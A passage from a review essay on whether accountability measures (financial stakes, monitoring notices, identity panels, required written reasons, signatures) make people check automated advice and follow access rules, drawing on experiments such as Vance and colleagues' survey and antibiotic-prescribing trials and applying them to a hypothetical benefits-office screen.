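The recruiters in Kupfer's experiment had nothing to lose by choosing badly. If reminders fail because they carry no consequences, real stakes should work better. Haduong and Smith (2024) tested this with financial stakes in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

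The researchers recruited 302 people online to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, or a written explanation that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT.

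Each participant worked under three payment schemes, with eight reviews in each. The basic scheme paid 50 cents for every correct answer. Another paid the same bonus but deducted 80 cents for every wrong answer. The last paid the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

Haduong and Smith expected the threatened loss to make people use the AI more sensibly, but they did not find this improvement. They measured how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer kept it when the advice was wrong. Under the threatened loss, people kept right answers 6% less often when the AI gave no explanation and 8% less often when it gave a written one. With the written explanation, they also switched to correct advice 5% less often. These drops may be due to chance, because the payment scheme did not significantly predict either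 measure in the statistical models. It did predict final accuracy, which was slightly lower under time pressure. People took about 30 seconds per review without the timer and about 20 with it, although the timer allowed 30.

Higher stakes might not help because the reviews are hard to judge. People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A participant with that accuracy would lose an average of 8.5 cents per review under the scheme with deductions (0.55 × 50 − 0.45 × 80). Trying harder would not have helped much, because participants had no separate record to check, such as a payslip. They had only the text of the review, which they had already read, and an AI that seemed more confident than they were.

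Facing financial consequences is also different from being held accountable. Haduong and Smith's participants faced such consequences, but nobody asked them to justify an answer. Real managers face both. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 study by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility led managers to use AI advice less appropriately, though that study asked managers how they would behave and did not observe them at work.

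Having to answer to someone can make automated advice more attractive. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compare managers' operating decisions with reporting decisions, where accountability is higher. They argue that the benefits of accountability may have limits, because people may make worse decisions when they try to anticipate what a third party prefers. Their argument resembles Tetlock's acceptability heuristic. If a benefits officer's auditor trusts the software, a harsher penalty for being overruled would give the officer another reason to accept its recommendation.

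### Why the results differ

One possible explanation for the null results is that people did not notice or believe that they were accountable. Kupfer and colleagues tested for this after the task by asking participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR". The reminded group averaged 3.50 and the control group 2.64. This difference shows that the reminded group remembered the text, but not that they felt more responsible than the control group, because only the reminded group had read about the GDPR in the instructions. A control participant who felt entirely responsible for the choice could still have disagreed with the statement.

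Kupfer and colleagues note that people in an experiment generally expect the researchers to evaluate them, a problem Skitka's team had also met. If the control group already felt watched, a message about responsibility would have added little to that feeling.

Wilkins's experiment supports this explanation, because he tried to stop the control group from feeling watched. Forty students spent 16 minutes playing a hospital scheduling game alongside a computer agent, and could share doctors, nurses and surgeons with it. Wilkins told half of them that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make this convincing. The training slides for the other half said a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards "to justify your strategies".

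The students who expected an interview shared many more resources with the agent, an average of 13.9 compared with 9.25 in the other group. As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients (57.95 against 53.2), but the students' own hospital treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6), and the combined total did not differ significantly between the groups.

Wilkins thinks the accountable students were more engaged with the system as a whole. They may also have picked a strategy that would sound good in an interview, since generosity is easy to justify. Either way, the game did not require anyone to check automated advice, so the experiment shows only that a written message can change how people work with a machine if they would otherwise believe that nothing is being recorded. Few office workers believe that, so another notice on the benefits screen would be more like Kupfer's reminder than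 Wilkins's interview.

The size of the consequences explains little of the difference between the studies' results. Haduong and Smith's participants had money to lose and did not use the advice better, while Skitka's trained students faced no penalty and made fewer commission errors. The threat of losing a job might still improve how people use advice, even though the 80 cents at stake in Haduong and Smith's study did not.

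Kupfer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that process accountability improves performance but outcome accountability does not. This does not fit their experiment very well, since the reminder told participants they would answer questions about their reasoning.

The best-supported explanation is that people check more when they have a specific reason to doubt the aid. Skitka ordered one group to verify and told another why people fail to verify. Kupfer told participants to verify in both a reminder and a warning, but explained only in the warning that the dashboard might be wrong. In both experiments, only the group that heard about errors differed clearly from the control group. But the messages did not specify which mistakes to look for, which may be why some of the extra checking in Kupfer's experiment was misdirected. How long a check takes presumably matters too.

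These experiments provide little evidence on whether feedback teaches people where to look. Haduong and Smith gave no feedback after the two practice reviews, to keep people's trust in the AI constant. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier studies of simulated process control, in which people who had experienced the system's errors during training later relied on it less and checked it more. They conclude that seeing a failure may influence people more than reading about one, and suggest planting errors in a working system and pointing out the ones that users overlook.

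For the benefits screen, this evidence supports a notice such as "This software sometimes counts a one-off payment as monthly income. Compare its figure with the payslips." This invented wording is more specific than anything Skitka or Kupfer tested, because it identifies the mistake and where to find it. It might also lead the officer to skip checking claims that include no back payment. The notice could add that a reviewer will ask how the officer reached the decision. But Kupfer's experiment cannot show whether promising a review would add anything to the warning, because the people who heard about the dashboard's errors were not the ones who expected questions about their reasoning.

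## Showing users their identity, their logged actions and other people

The officer's name and the log notice on the benefits screen are cheap to add and take up none of the officer's time.

The most detailed test of such features comes from information security and concerns snooping by employees. Many employees need access to a large set of records to do their jobs, and nothing stops them from opening the file of a neighbour or a former classmate. In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) tested whether the design of a user interface could discourage this.

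### Four features and how they should work

The researchers designed one feature for each of four perceptions that they expected to make people feel accountable.

Identifiability is the knowledge that other people can link your actions to you. The feature was a panel showing the employee's staff photo, name, employee number, job title and department. Anyone who logs in under their own name is already identifiable, but Vance and colleagues argue that identifiability comes in degrees. Working through a computer can make people feel less like distinct individuals, and a photo may counteract this because people are very sensitive to faces. They cite a 1976 study in which children who went trick-or-treating alone were much less likely to take extra candy than children in groups.

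Expectation of evaluation is the belief that someone will assess your conduct against a standard and that the assessment will have consequences. A log creates this belief only if users think somebody reads it. The researchers give the example of an audit trail showing that other users have been audited. Seeing it should make people concerned about how they will look to an auditor, so that they compare their own conduct with the rules.

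Awareness of monitoring means being conscious, while working, that the system is tracking what you do. A screen can create this awareness by listing the records that users have opened, changed or deleted, and when.

Social presence is the awareness that other people are using the system. A screen might show which colleagues are logged in and what they are working on. They might ask what you are doing, so you have a reason to be ready with an answer.

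By this scheme, the benefits screen provides a little identifiability and some awareness of monitoring. It doesn't show the officer any other people or any sign that someone evaluates the log.

All four features are supposed to make people think systematically about what they are doing. Vance and colleagues took this idea from earlier theory and did not measure systematic thinking, so their results cannot show whether the features increased it.

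### The survey of university employees

The study took place at a large private university in the United States, whose academic records system covered about 1.54 million people. Employees had broad access so that they could help any current or former student. A federal privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, restricted how they could use that access.

The researchers invited 1,190 users of the system to complete a survey, and 318 (27%) did. Each first answered three questions about how accountable they felt in the existing system, then read a short story about an employee who broke the access policy. In one, Ethan looks up the record of a student he knows because he is curious how the student is doing. In others, an employee gives a woman her husband's transcript, tells a worried father about his daughter's grades, or gives a professor personal details of students in a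 research project.

Next, each employee saw four mock login screens, chosen at random from 16 that covered every combination of the four features being present or absent. For each screen, they estimated the chance that they would act as the character had, from 0% to 100%, and then answered the accountability questions again. The 318 employees produced 1,272 sets of ratings.

This method, called a factorial survey, separates the effects of the features well because the researchers varied them independently. It also makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. The employees answered the same questions four times as features appeared and disappeared, and labels on the screens marked the ones present. Someone who sees a new panel labeled as a monitoring feature may report feeling more accountable because that is the obvious answer.

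Vance and colleagues checked whether people had answered in ways that made them look good. They were mainly concerned that the photo might have made employees doubt that the survey was anonymous. When they removed the photo panel from the analysis, the other results hardly changed. This eases the concern about the photo, but people may still have guessed what the researchers expected from all four features.

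### How large the effects were

The three accountability questions each used a scale from 1 to 7, so total scores could range from 3 to 21. The table shows how much each feature raised that total and lowered the stated intention to break the policy.

| Feature | Rise in perceived accountability | Rise as a share of the 18-point range | Fall in intention, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
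| Identifiability | 0.793 | 4.4% | 0.121 |
| Expectation of evaluation | 1.120 | 6.2% | 0.201 |
| Awareness of monitoring | 1.207 | 6.7% | 0.226 |
| Social presence | 0.324 | 1.8% | 0.128 |
| Sum of the four | 3.444 | 19.1% | 0.676 |

All the effects in the table were statistically significant. The evaluation and monitoring features raised perceived accountability most, by similar amounts, and social presence raised it least.

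Vance and colleagues also report that accountability rose by an average of 1.58 points between the first set of questions and the later ones. They call this a 26.3% increase, which treats the 1.58 points as a change on a single question's scale from 1 to 7. The 1.58 points are almost certainly a change in the total score, because each feature appeared on about half of the screens, and half of 3.444 is 1.72, which is close to 1.58. On the total scale, the increase is about 9% of the range.

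The researchers then estimated that intention fell by 0.187 points for every extra point of perceived accountability. They called this a "very large effect size" because they calculated that intention could fall by as much as 5.76 points out of 10. They got that figure by multiplying 0.187 by 32, the full range of changes in accountability that they observed. (The product is actually 5.98.) This calculation compares the person whose sense of accountability fell the most with the person whose sense of it rose the most. No screen had that large an effect on average. All four features together raised accountability by 3.444 points, which implies a fall in intention of about 0.64 points (3.444 × 0.187).

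Even 0.64 may be too high for a scale from 0 to 10, because the coefficient of 0.187 probably applies to the sum of two survey answers about intention, which runs from 0 to 20. One clue is that Vance and colleagues report an overall average intention of 2.19 in one appendix table and an average of 1.40 for a screen with no features in another. The features only lowered intention, so the overall average could not be higher than 1.40 if both tables used the same scale. If the coefficient applies to the sum, the part of the effect that passes through accountability is about 0.32 points out of 10.

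Employees put the chance that they would break the policy at about 14% with no features on the screen, and the estimate falls to about 7% with all four, assuming that the effects add up. A privacy officer would welcome a fall of about half if it carried over to behaviour, but it is only seven percentage points because few employees said they were likely to break the policy even without the features.

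Intention also depended on the kind of request. In the researchers' model, it was 1.30 points higher for the professor's request than for Ethan's idle curiosity. The features' effect through accountability was about half as large, at 0.64 points on the same scale. The university's compliance officer had suggested the professor story because employees often did not realise that such a request broke the law. A photo or a log notice does not help an employee who thinks the request is legitimate.

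An earlier survey by the same researchers, *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013), found larger effects. The respondents were students imagining a system they had never used. They read descriptions of the four mechanisms, which the survey called identifiability, awareness of logging, awareness of audit and electronic presence. The four effects on intention sum to 2.81, about four times the 0.68 for the employees. The designs differ in several ways, but the gap fits the finding by Aleksovska and colleagues that accountability affects students more than professionals.

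### Whether the features worked by making people feel accountable

These features could reduce snooping because people expect to have to explain themselves, because they fear punishment, or because they generally want to fit in. Vance and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis, which divides a feature's effect into a part that works through perceived accountability and a remaining direct part.

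The paper clearly explains how to read its results. If the indirect part differs from zero and the direct part does not, accountability explains the whole effect, and mediation is full. If both parts differ from zero, mediation is partial. But the labels in the paper's main table are reversed.

| Feature | 95% confidence interval for the direct part | Label in the article | Label that follows from the rule |
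|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | −0.022 to 0.252 | Partial | Full |
| Awareness of monitoring | 0.108 to 0.513 | Full | Partial |
| Expectation of evaluation | 0.059 to 0.377 | Full | Partial |
| Social presence | 0.035 to 0.366 | Full | Partial |

Only the interval for identifiability includes zero. In the appendices, Vance and colleagues correctly describe identifiability as fully mediated and the other three features as partially mediated. In the article itself, they repeat the mistaken labels and suggest that seeing one's own identity has a psychological effect beyond accountability. The results support the opposite conclusion, because the photo panel had no detectable effect except through accountability, whereas the other features also discouraged people in some other way. One plausible explanation for the monitoring feature's additional effect is fear of getting caught.

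Even with the labels corrected, the analysis is weak evidence about causes, because employees stated their intention before rating their accountability for each screen. Someone who had just said they would not open a student's record might have reported feeling accountable in order to be consistent.

The researchers also tested whether some features had a larger or smaller effect together than their separate effects would predict. Showing monitoring together with signs of evaluation lowered intention more than predicted. This makes sense if people worry about a log mainly when they think someone reads it, as Bovens's distinction between transparency and accountability would suggest. Showing identity together with monitoring lowered intention less than predicted, which is discouraging for the benefits screen, since it combines a name with a log notice. But the researchers ran this analysis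 after seeing the main results, and neither pairing remained significant in a more complicated model. The findings justify testing a log notice with and without evidence of audits, but not yet redesigning anything.

### Notices and logs in real use

The employees in these surveys only predicted what they would do. People underreport their willingness to break rules, and someone who intends to respect privacy may still open a record when bored. Evidence from real systems is therefore more valuable, although none of it comes from tests of the same four panels.

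*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre in the United States. It involved 444 medical staff whom a monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without authorisation. That night, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital took no disciplinary action until the trial was over.

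Over the seven months of the trial, 4 of the 219 who received the email (2%) again opened a record without authorisation. In the other group, 90 of 225 (40%) did so, committing 326 further violations. All but 13 of those violations involved the same patient as the first violation.

The system monitored both groups equally, but only one group received emails, addressed to them by name and sent within hours of a particular act, showing that someone had noticed it. In Vance and colleagues' terms, the email combined identifiability, monitoring and evaluation. A notice that appears at every login can't be this specific, and staff who see it daily have no reason to think that anyone has looked at their work.

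The email may also have worked by teaching staff the rule, since some may have thought they were allowed to keep looking at one particular patient's record. Jiang and colleagues call the study a nonrandomised trial but say they selected the recipients randomly, so it is unclear how the groups were formed. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access. The difference between 2% and 40% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the figure would probably differ at another hospital.

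General warnings have had much less effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reviewed three randomised trials of warning banners shown to hackers. The researchers set up vulnerable computers on university networks, and some of these computers displayed a warning when an intruder got in. The short version read, "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded." The long version also mentioned disciplinary proceedings and criminal penalties.

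In the first trial, with 660 computers, the banner did not significantly change whether intruders typed commands during their first visit or whether they came back. In the second, with 86 computers, visits were shorter when the banner appeared, but intruders were no more likely to leave at once and returned about as often. In the third, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed who could use its files. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective".

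Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), who ran the first trial, were more positive. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, they report that the banner made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits, and describe this as "modest support" for the idea that warnings restrain offenders. Both readings can be right, because one covers all first visits and the other only the longer ones. But an effect limited to some visits is less convincing unless the researchers had predicted it.

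A message about monitoring gives intruders little reason to think that anyone can identify them, because they have broken in from an unknown location. An employee who has logged in under their own name has more to fear from the same message. The trials therefore show that a statement about monitoring can have very little effect on its own, but they don't show that a log notice is useless at work.

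Logs can also be shown to the people whose data they cover. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* compares the systems in Denmark, Estonia and Australia. In all three countries, patients can see the log of activity on their own records and report anything irregular. Denmark also sends patients a letter if a doctor who isn't treating them opens their record, and auditors check random samples of the logs. The auditors find a small number of abuses each year, a few of which lead to a sentence. These counts don't measure how many people the system deters, since a low number could mean that doctors behave well or that the checks miss a lot.

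In Irish focus groups described in *What influences a person's willingness to share health information*, many participants thought that letting people see who had opened their records would deter snooping by neighbours and relatives. Some thought that regular audits would also increase trust in the health service. These are only opinions about what would happen, but they suggest that people may value seeing who has opened their records even if it does not change how staff behave. A survey of employees would miss this possible benefit.

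Later work suggests that some people will be harder to deter than others. Eargle, Vance and Lowry report that the effect of accountability mechanisms depends on how impulsive people are and how morally serious they think the violation is. Ormond, Kam and Menard (2019), in *Eating the Forbidden Fruit*, argue that curiosity can lead people to break security policies even when the likely costs far exceed the benefits. Menard, Kam and colleagues (2020), in *Using Accountability Theory to Determine How Curiosity Affects Policy Compliance*, proposed a survey to test whether curiosity weakens the effect of the features studied by Vance and colleagues, but the paper contains no results. The question matters because a person who opens a record out of curiosity may not stop to consider the consequences or the photo shown on the screen.

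### Making people visible to one another

Social presence had the smallest effect on perceived accountability in the 2015 survey. An older idea from interface design may help explain why. In *Social Translucence* (2000), Erickson and Kellogg describe a door in their IBM building that could hit anyone standing behind it. A sign asking people to open the door slowly did little. They contrast the sign with a glass window in the door, which would let people see one another.

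They give three reasons why the window works. First, people notice a human figure more readily than a printed sign (visibility). Second, once they know that someone is there, they follow the ordinary rule against hitting people with doors (awareness). Third, even a person who doesn't care about hurting others will be careful, because "I know that you know that I know you are there", so the person cannot later claim not to have seen anyone (accountability).

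Erickson and Kellogg point out that these three properties usually occur together in physical space but can occur separately on a computer. A list of colleagues who are logged in provides visibility and little else. The benefits officer can see that a colleague is online, but the colleague cannot see the claim, and both of them know this. By that reasoning, the list has little in common with the glass door. A shared case file would be more like the door if it showed a colleague which documents the officer had opened and showed the officer that the colleague was looking.

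They also describe 30 authors who organised the chapters of a book by laying them out on the floor. Anyone could move any chapter without explaining why, but people who did so usually gave their reasons to whoever was standing nearby, and the discussion that followed often improved the arrangement. The presence of others led people to justify their choices without a form or a reminder. This anecdote involves a friendly group with plenty of time to talk, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it works.

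Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucence" over "transparency" because they did not want systems to show everything. In an election, voters should be able to vote in private, while vote counters should work in public. A benefits office needs a similar balance, because officers might stop exploring doubts about a claim if colleagues could see every hesitation and half-written note.

Evidence is mixed on whether a picture of a person can affect behaviour, as seeing other people might. In 2006, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts tested this in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks by putting money in a box. The price notice carried a picture of eyes in some weeks and flowers in others, and people paid nearly three times as much per drink in the weeks with eyes. Many similar experiments followed, and in 2017 Northover and colleagues combined results from these in two meta-analyses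 and found that pictures of eyes did not make people more generous. A 2019 review by Dear, Dutton and Fox found that such pictures did reduce antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft.

These findings may be compatible, because discouraging bad behaviour is different from encouraging good behaviour. Either way, a designer has little reason to put a picture of eyes on the benefits screen. Unlike someone stealing coffee, an officer who approves a wrong refusal probably doesn't feel they are doing anything wrong. The officer also can't learn from a picture who will judge the decision or by what standard. Any effect may fade once the officer has seen the same eyes on several thousand claims.

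### When monitoring backfires

Vance and colleagues present their features as a gentler alternative to threats and sanctions, which can lower morale and provoke people into breaking the rules. But showing users their logged actions is still a form of surveillance, and the researchers accept that more accountability may not always be better. They cite a 2008 study by Breaux and colleagues in which accountability harmed people with abusive supervisors. They also cite a 2011 paper by Posey and colleagues, which links monitoring that feels invasive or unjust to the computer abuse by employees that monitoring is meant to prevent.

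In a 2023 meta-analysis, Ravid and colleagues combined studies that compared electronically monitored workers with unmonitored ones or varied how the monitoring worked. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers reported somewhat more stress. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was open and less invasive. A visible log is open, since it shows people what the organisation is recording, but it may be invasive if it lists every click.

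Monitoring can also undermine people's sense of responsibility. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues found that employees who were told that their employer was monitoring them were more likely to cheat on a task. They suggest that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was smaller when people thought that their organisation treated them fairly. This matters for automated advice because, in Skitka's flight simulations, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors. An officer who believes that auditors will catch any mistake may leave the checking to them.

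*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analysed 303 survey responses from staff at a medical centre in Taiwan. Staff who thought punishment was more certain or more severe also said they were more likely to follow the privacy policy. Computer monitoring changed the strength of the link between certainty of punishment and intention to comply. The researchers recommend monitoring, but only as much as regulations require. That limit is their judgement, because the survey did not measure costs such as stress or lost trust.

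### Refraining from snooping and checking advice

The evidence on standing displays and notices concerns people who might do something forbidden. These features may not help the benefits officer, whose problem is different.

An employee who feels watched can avoid trouble by not opening a record. This takes no effort or skill, and the employee usually knows which act the organisation would object to. Catching the miscounted back payment is harder, even for an officer who feels watched, because the officer has to suspect that something is wrong, open the payslip, know the rule and then disagree with the software. A photo at the top of the screen might motivate the officer, but it doesn't help with any of those steps.

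The features could even discourage people from overruling automated advice. Vance and colleagues argue that accountability should reduce snooping, citing earlier research in which it made people more conforming, more conservative and less willing to take risks. Those tendencies keep people out of records they shouldn't open, but they also favour accepting an automated recommendation. A log that marks only the decisions in which an officer overruled the system would add to the pressure to accept, because it would draw attention to those decisions and not to approvals made without checking.

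A designer can at least choose what the log displays. For example, the benefits screen could show, "You have not opened the payslips for this claim. Reviewers see which documents you used." This invented notice combines monitoring with evaluation, the more promising pairing in the 2015 survey. It is also about the current claim, as the hospital's email was about a particular record, and it directs the officer to the payslips. These studies did not test such a notice, and officers could clear it by opening the payslips without reading them.

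## Asking for a written reason or a signature

An officer can open a payslip without reading it, but writing about an unread payslip is harder. A designer might therefore require the officer to write a reason before pressing "Approve", or to sign a confirmation that they have looked at the evidence. Both take some of the officer's time on every claim, unlike a name or a log notice.

### What a reason box can do

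Suppose the benefits screen has a text box labelled "Why are you approving this refusal?" Having to fill it in interrupts an officer who was about to press a button and makes the officer look for grounds. An officer who starts to write "income over the limit" may wonder where the income figure came from. The answer also becomes a record that an appeals tribunal can use months later. If the officer expects someone to read and question the answer, the box creates accountability too.

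If nobody reads the reasons, this last effect disappears and the others weaken. New officers may take the question seriously at first, but many will type "ok" every time once they discover that the system accepts it. They still lose a few seconds, but they no longer look for grounds, and the record is useless to the tribunal.

If only some choices require a reason, the box can also affect which one people pick, even if nobody reads the reasons. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explain that asking people to justify one option makes the other the default, the option they get if they take no special action. People may assume that the default is the recommended choice. It is also less work, and people tend to regret a bad result less when they did nothing to bring it about.

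### The antibiotic trial

Persell and colleagues wrote the protocol for what became the best-known trial of a box asking for a written reason. Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, although viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections in adults. The researchers suspected that most clinicians already knew the guidelines and that more education would therefore achieve little.

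*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reported results for 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following interventions for 18 months.

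- **Accountable justification.** Clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw an alert summarising the guideline. If they still wanted to prescribe, the instruction was to "check the box and write your reason for doing so". They had to use their own words, because there was no menu. The alert warned that colleagues would be able to see the reason in the patient's record. If clinicians left the box blank, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Cancelling the prescription required no reason.
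- **Suggested alternatives.** Clinicians saw a list of other treatments that they could order, along with leaflets for the patient.
- **Peer comparison.** Clinicians received regular emails about their own prescribing. Those with the lowest rates read "You are a top performer", and the rest read that they were not and were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics.

The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that did not require them. The last two columns come from a follow-up by Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, as reported in CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The follow-up used a separate analysis, so its starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final rates.

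| Intervention | Start of trial | After 18 months | Start of follow-up | 12 months after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

During the trial, prescribing fell 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than with education alone, and 5.2 points more with peer comparison. Both effects were statistically significant. The estimate for suggested alternatives was similar, at 5.0 points, but not statistically significant.

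Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the practices that received only education. This may be because of the education, a general trend, or clinicians knowing that researchers were counting their prescriptions. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for the same kinds of illness fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, and none of the three interventions had a significant effect. An organisation that introduced a reason box without a control group could easily attribute the whole fall to the box.

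When the researchers removed the prompts, much of the benefit disappeared. Prescribing rose by 4.1 points in the justification group and fell by 2.4 points in the control group, a difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 8.8; Healio, *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, 2017). After a year, the justification group was no longer significantly better than the control group, but the peer comparison group still was. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts stopped appearing, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. They advise institutions to consider keeping such interventions long term.

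This trial was about prescribing habits, and none of the clinicians had to judge automated advice that might be wrong. The alert stated a guideline that the researchers had good reason to trust, and the aim was to get more clinicians to follow it. The results therefore don't show that clinicians examined their patients more carefully. A prompt that only made prescribing more tedious might also have reduced the number of prescriptions.

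### Later trials of required reasons

The antibiotic trial cannot show how much the reason mattered, because the same alert also contained the guideline and the warning about a blank box. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the reason's effect. It studied opioid prescriptions for 22,616 patients with new pain at 48 practices. Clinicians at every practice saw an alert with a guideline when they prescribed an opioid, and those at half the practices also had to type a reason that would be visible in the patient's record.

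The reason requirement had no clear effect. The adjusted odds of an opioid prescription were 26% lower with the requirement, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. The trial was less informative than planned because only 3.1% of patients received an opioid, not the expected 20% or so. The alert may also have missed many prescriptions, since the researchers recorded clinicians seeing it after ordering an opioid only 447 times, while 703 patients were prescribed one.

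Leaving the box blank also mattered less in this trial. The researchers did not insert a statement that the clinician had given no justification, because the committees that oversaw the record systems asked them not to. A clinician could therefore ignore the box without visible embarrassment.

Across all the practices, clinicians went ahead with 88% of the prescriptions after seeing the alert. Kraemer and colleagues suspect the clinicians had already made up their minds. This would fit Tetlock's finding that people defend positions they have committed to. But it can't fully explain why the two trials differed, because the antibiotic alert also appeared after the clinician had placed an order.

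A third trial also used the statement about a missing reason. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts with 371 clinicians at 60 practices. Two of the alerts aimed to reduce PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or older, and urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or older. They described the harms of testing and the relevant professional norms. According to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*, clinicians who went ahead with a PSA test without giving a reason were warned that "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". A third alert, about overtreating diabetes, had no reason box.

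Compared with education alone, the annual rate fell by 8.7 per 100 patients for PSA tests, 5.5 for urine tests and 1.4 for diabetes overtreatment. The two targets with a reason box improved most. The box may explain this, but it may also be easier to skip a test than to reduce a treatment a patient already receives.

The PSA rate barely changed in the practices with alerts (a fall of 0.4) and rose by 8.2 in the others. The alerts may have prevented a similar rise, but the groups also differed at the start. The average rate was 30.9 per 100 patients in practices that later received the alerts and 18.7 in the rest, so some of the gap could have closed without the alerts.

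Clinicians could improve their score on the urine measure by recording symptoms more often, because the measure counted women who had a urine test but no recorded symptom or other specific reason for it. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell unnecessary tests from poor documentation in their data. Testing probably fell too, since the number of women tested dropped by 28% in the practices with alerts and 12% in the others. The urine effect lasted after the alerts stopped, but the PSA effect did not, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025).

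Several researchers worked on both the antibiotic trial and the 2024 trial. A separate team ran the opioid trial and found no clear effect. The evidence that reason boxes can change what clinicians order is fairly good, but it depends heavily on one group's designs, which combine the box with a guideline and an embarrassing default text.

### What clinicians write when they override alerts

People who are required to give a reason may still give a poor one. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle and colleagues, 2007) examined the reasons that prescribers at US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres had to give when they overrode a warning about a critical interaction between drugs. The researchers judged only about a fifth of these reasons useful for checking the order.

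Clinicians rarely fill in a comment box when it is optional. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, analysed alerts at NYU Langone Health in New York that advised clinicians to reduce diabetes treatment for older patients. The alerts appeared 66,634 times, and clinicians commented on 764 of them, or about 1%. A randomised trial of a package that included these alerts had found no significant change in prescribing.

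The few comments were informative. In 308 of them, clinicians disagreed with the guideline, often because they thought the patient was at low risk of overtreatment. Another 203 concerned alerts that did not fit the clinician's work, for example because a different clinician managed the patient's diabetes. In 69, the clinician mentioned the patient's preferences. Clinicians who comment may be unusually annoyed or conscientious, so these numbers don't show how common each objection was.

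If an alert keeps reaching the wrong clinician, the software is at fault, but a supervisor who reads the written reasons only to judge staff may never report the problem. Someone who can change the software should therefore read at least some of the reasons. Officers might also write better reasons if they saw that these led to repairs.

### Reasons for emergency access

A written reason might also make people more willing to do something unusual when the situation calls for it. Some hospitals and banks let employees override access restrictions in an emergency, a practice known as "breaking the glass". A doctor can then open the record of an unconscious patient from another ward, but a colleague can also use the override to read that record out of curiosity.

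*Justifying Breaking the Glass* (Eargle, Vance and colleagues, 2012) proposed that requiring people to give a reason could discourage improper access and encourage proper access. The researchers planned two laboratory experiments. In the first, they would pretend that a survey server had crashed and leave participants alone for about 15 minutes with a computer on which private browsing was forbidden. Participants who tried to visit an unrelated website would see a warning, and half would have to give a reason before continuing. The researchers would count the forbidden sites each group visited.

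In the second experiment, participants would need a restricted site to finish a task on time and would see a warning that administrators might review their visit. The researchers expected participants to be more willing to continue if they could explain why. This is plausible for the benefits officer too, who might worry about overruling the software and welcome a place to write "one-off back payment, see March payslip".

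The paper describes research in progress and contains no results. The researchers do not appear to have published either experiment. The first would also have left the mechanism unclear, since bored participants might visit fewer websites just to avoid typing a reason each time, even if they don't care who reads it. A third group that had to type something irrelevant would have helped to separate the effect of this nuisance from the effect of accountability.

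### Signing at the top of a form

A signature is quicker than a written reason, and for several years researchers seemed to have found an easy way to make it more effective. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end*, claimed that people were more honest if they signed an honesty statement before filling in a form. They reasoned that a signature at the bottom comes too late, after people have already lied.

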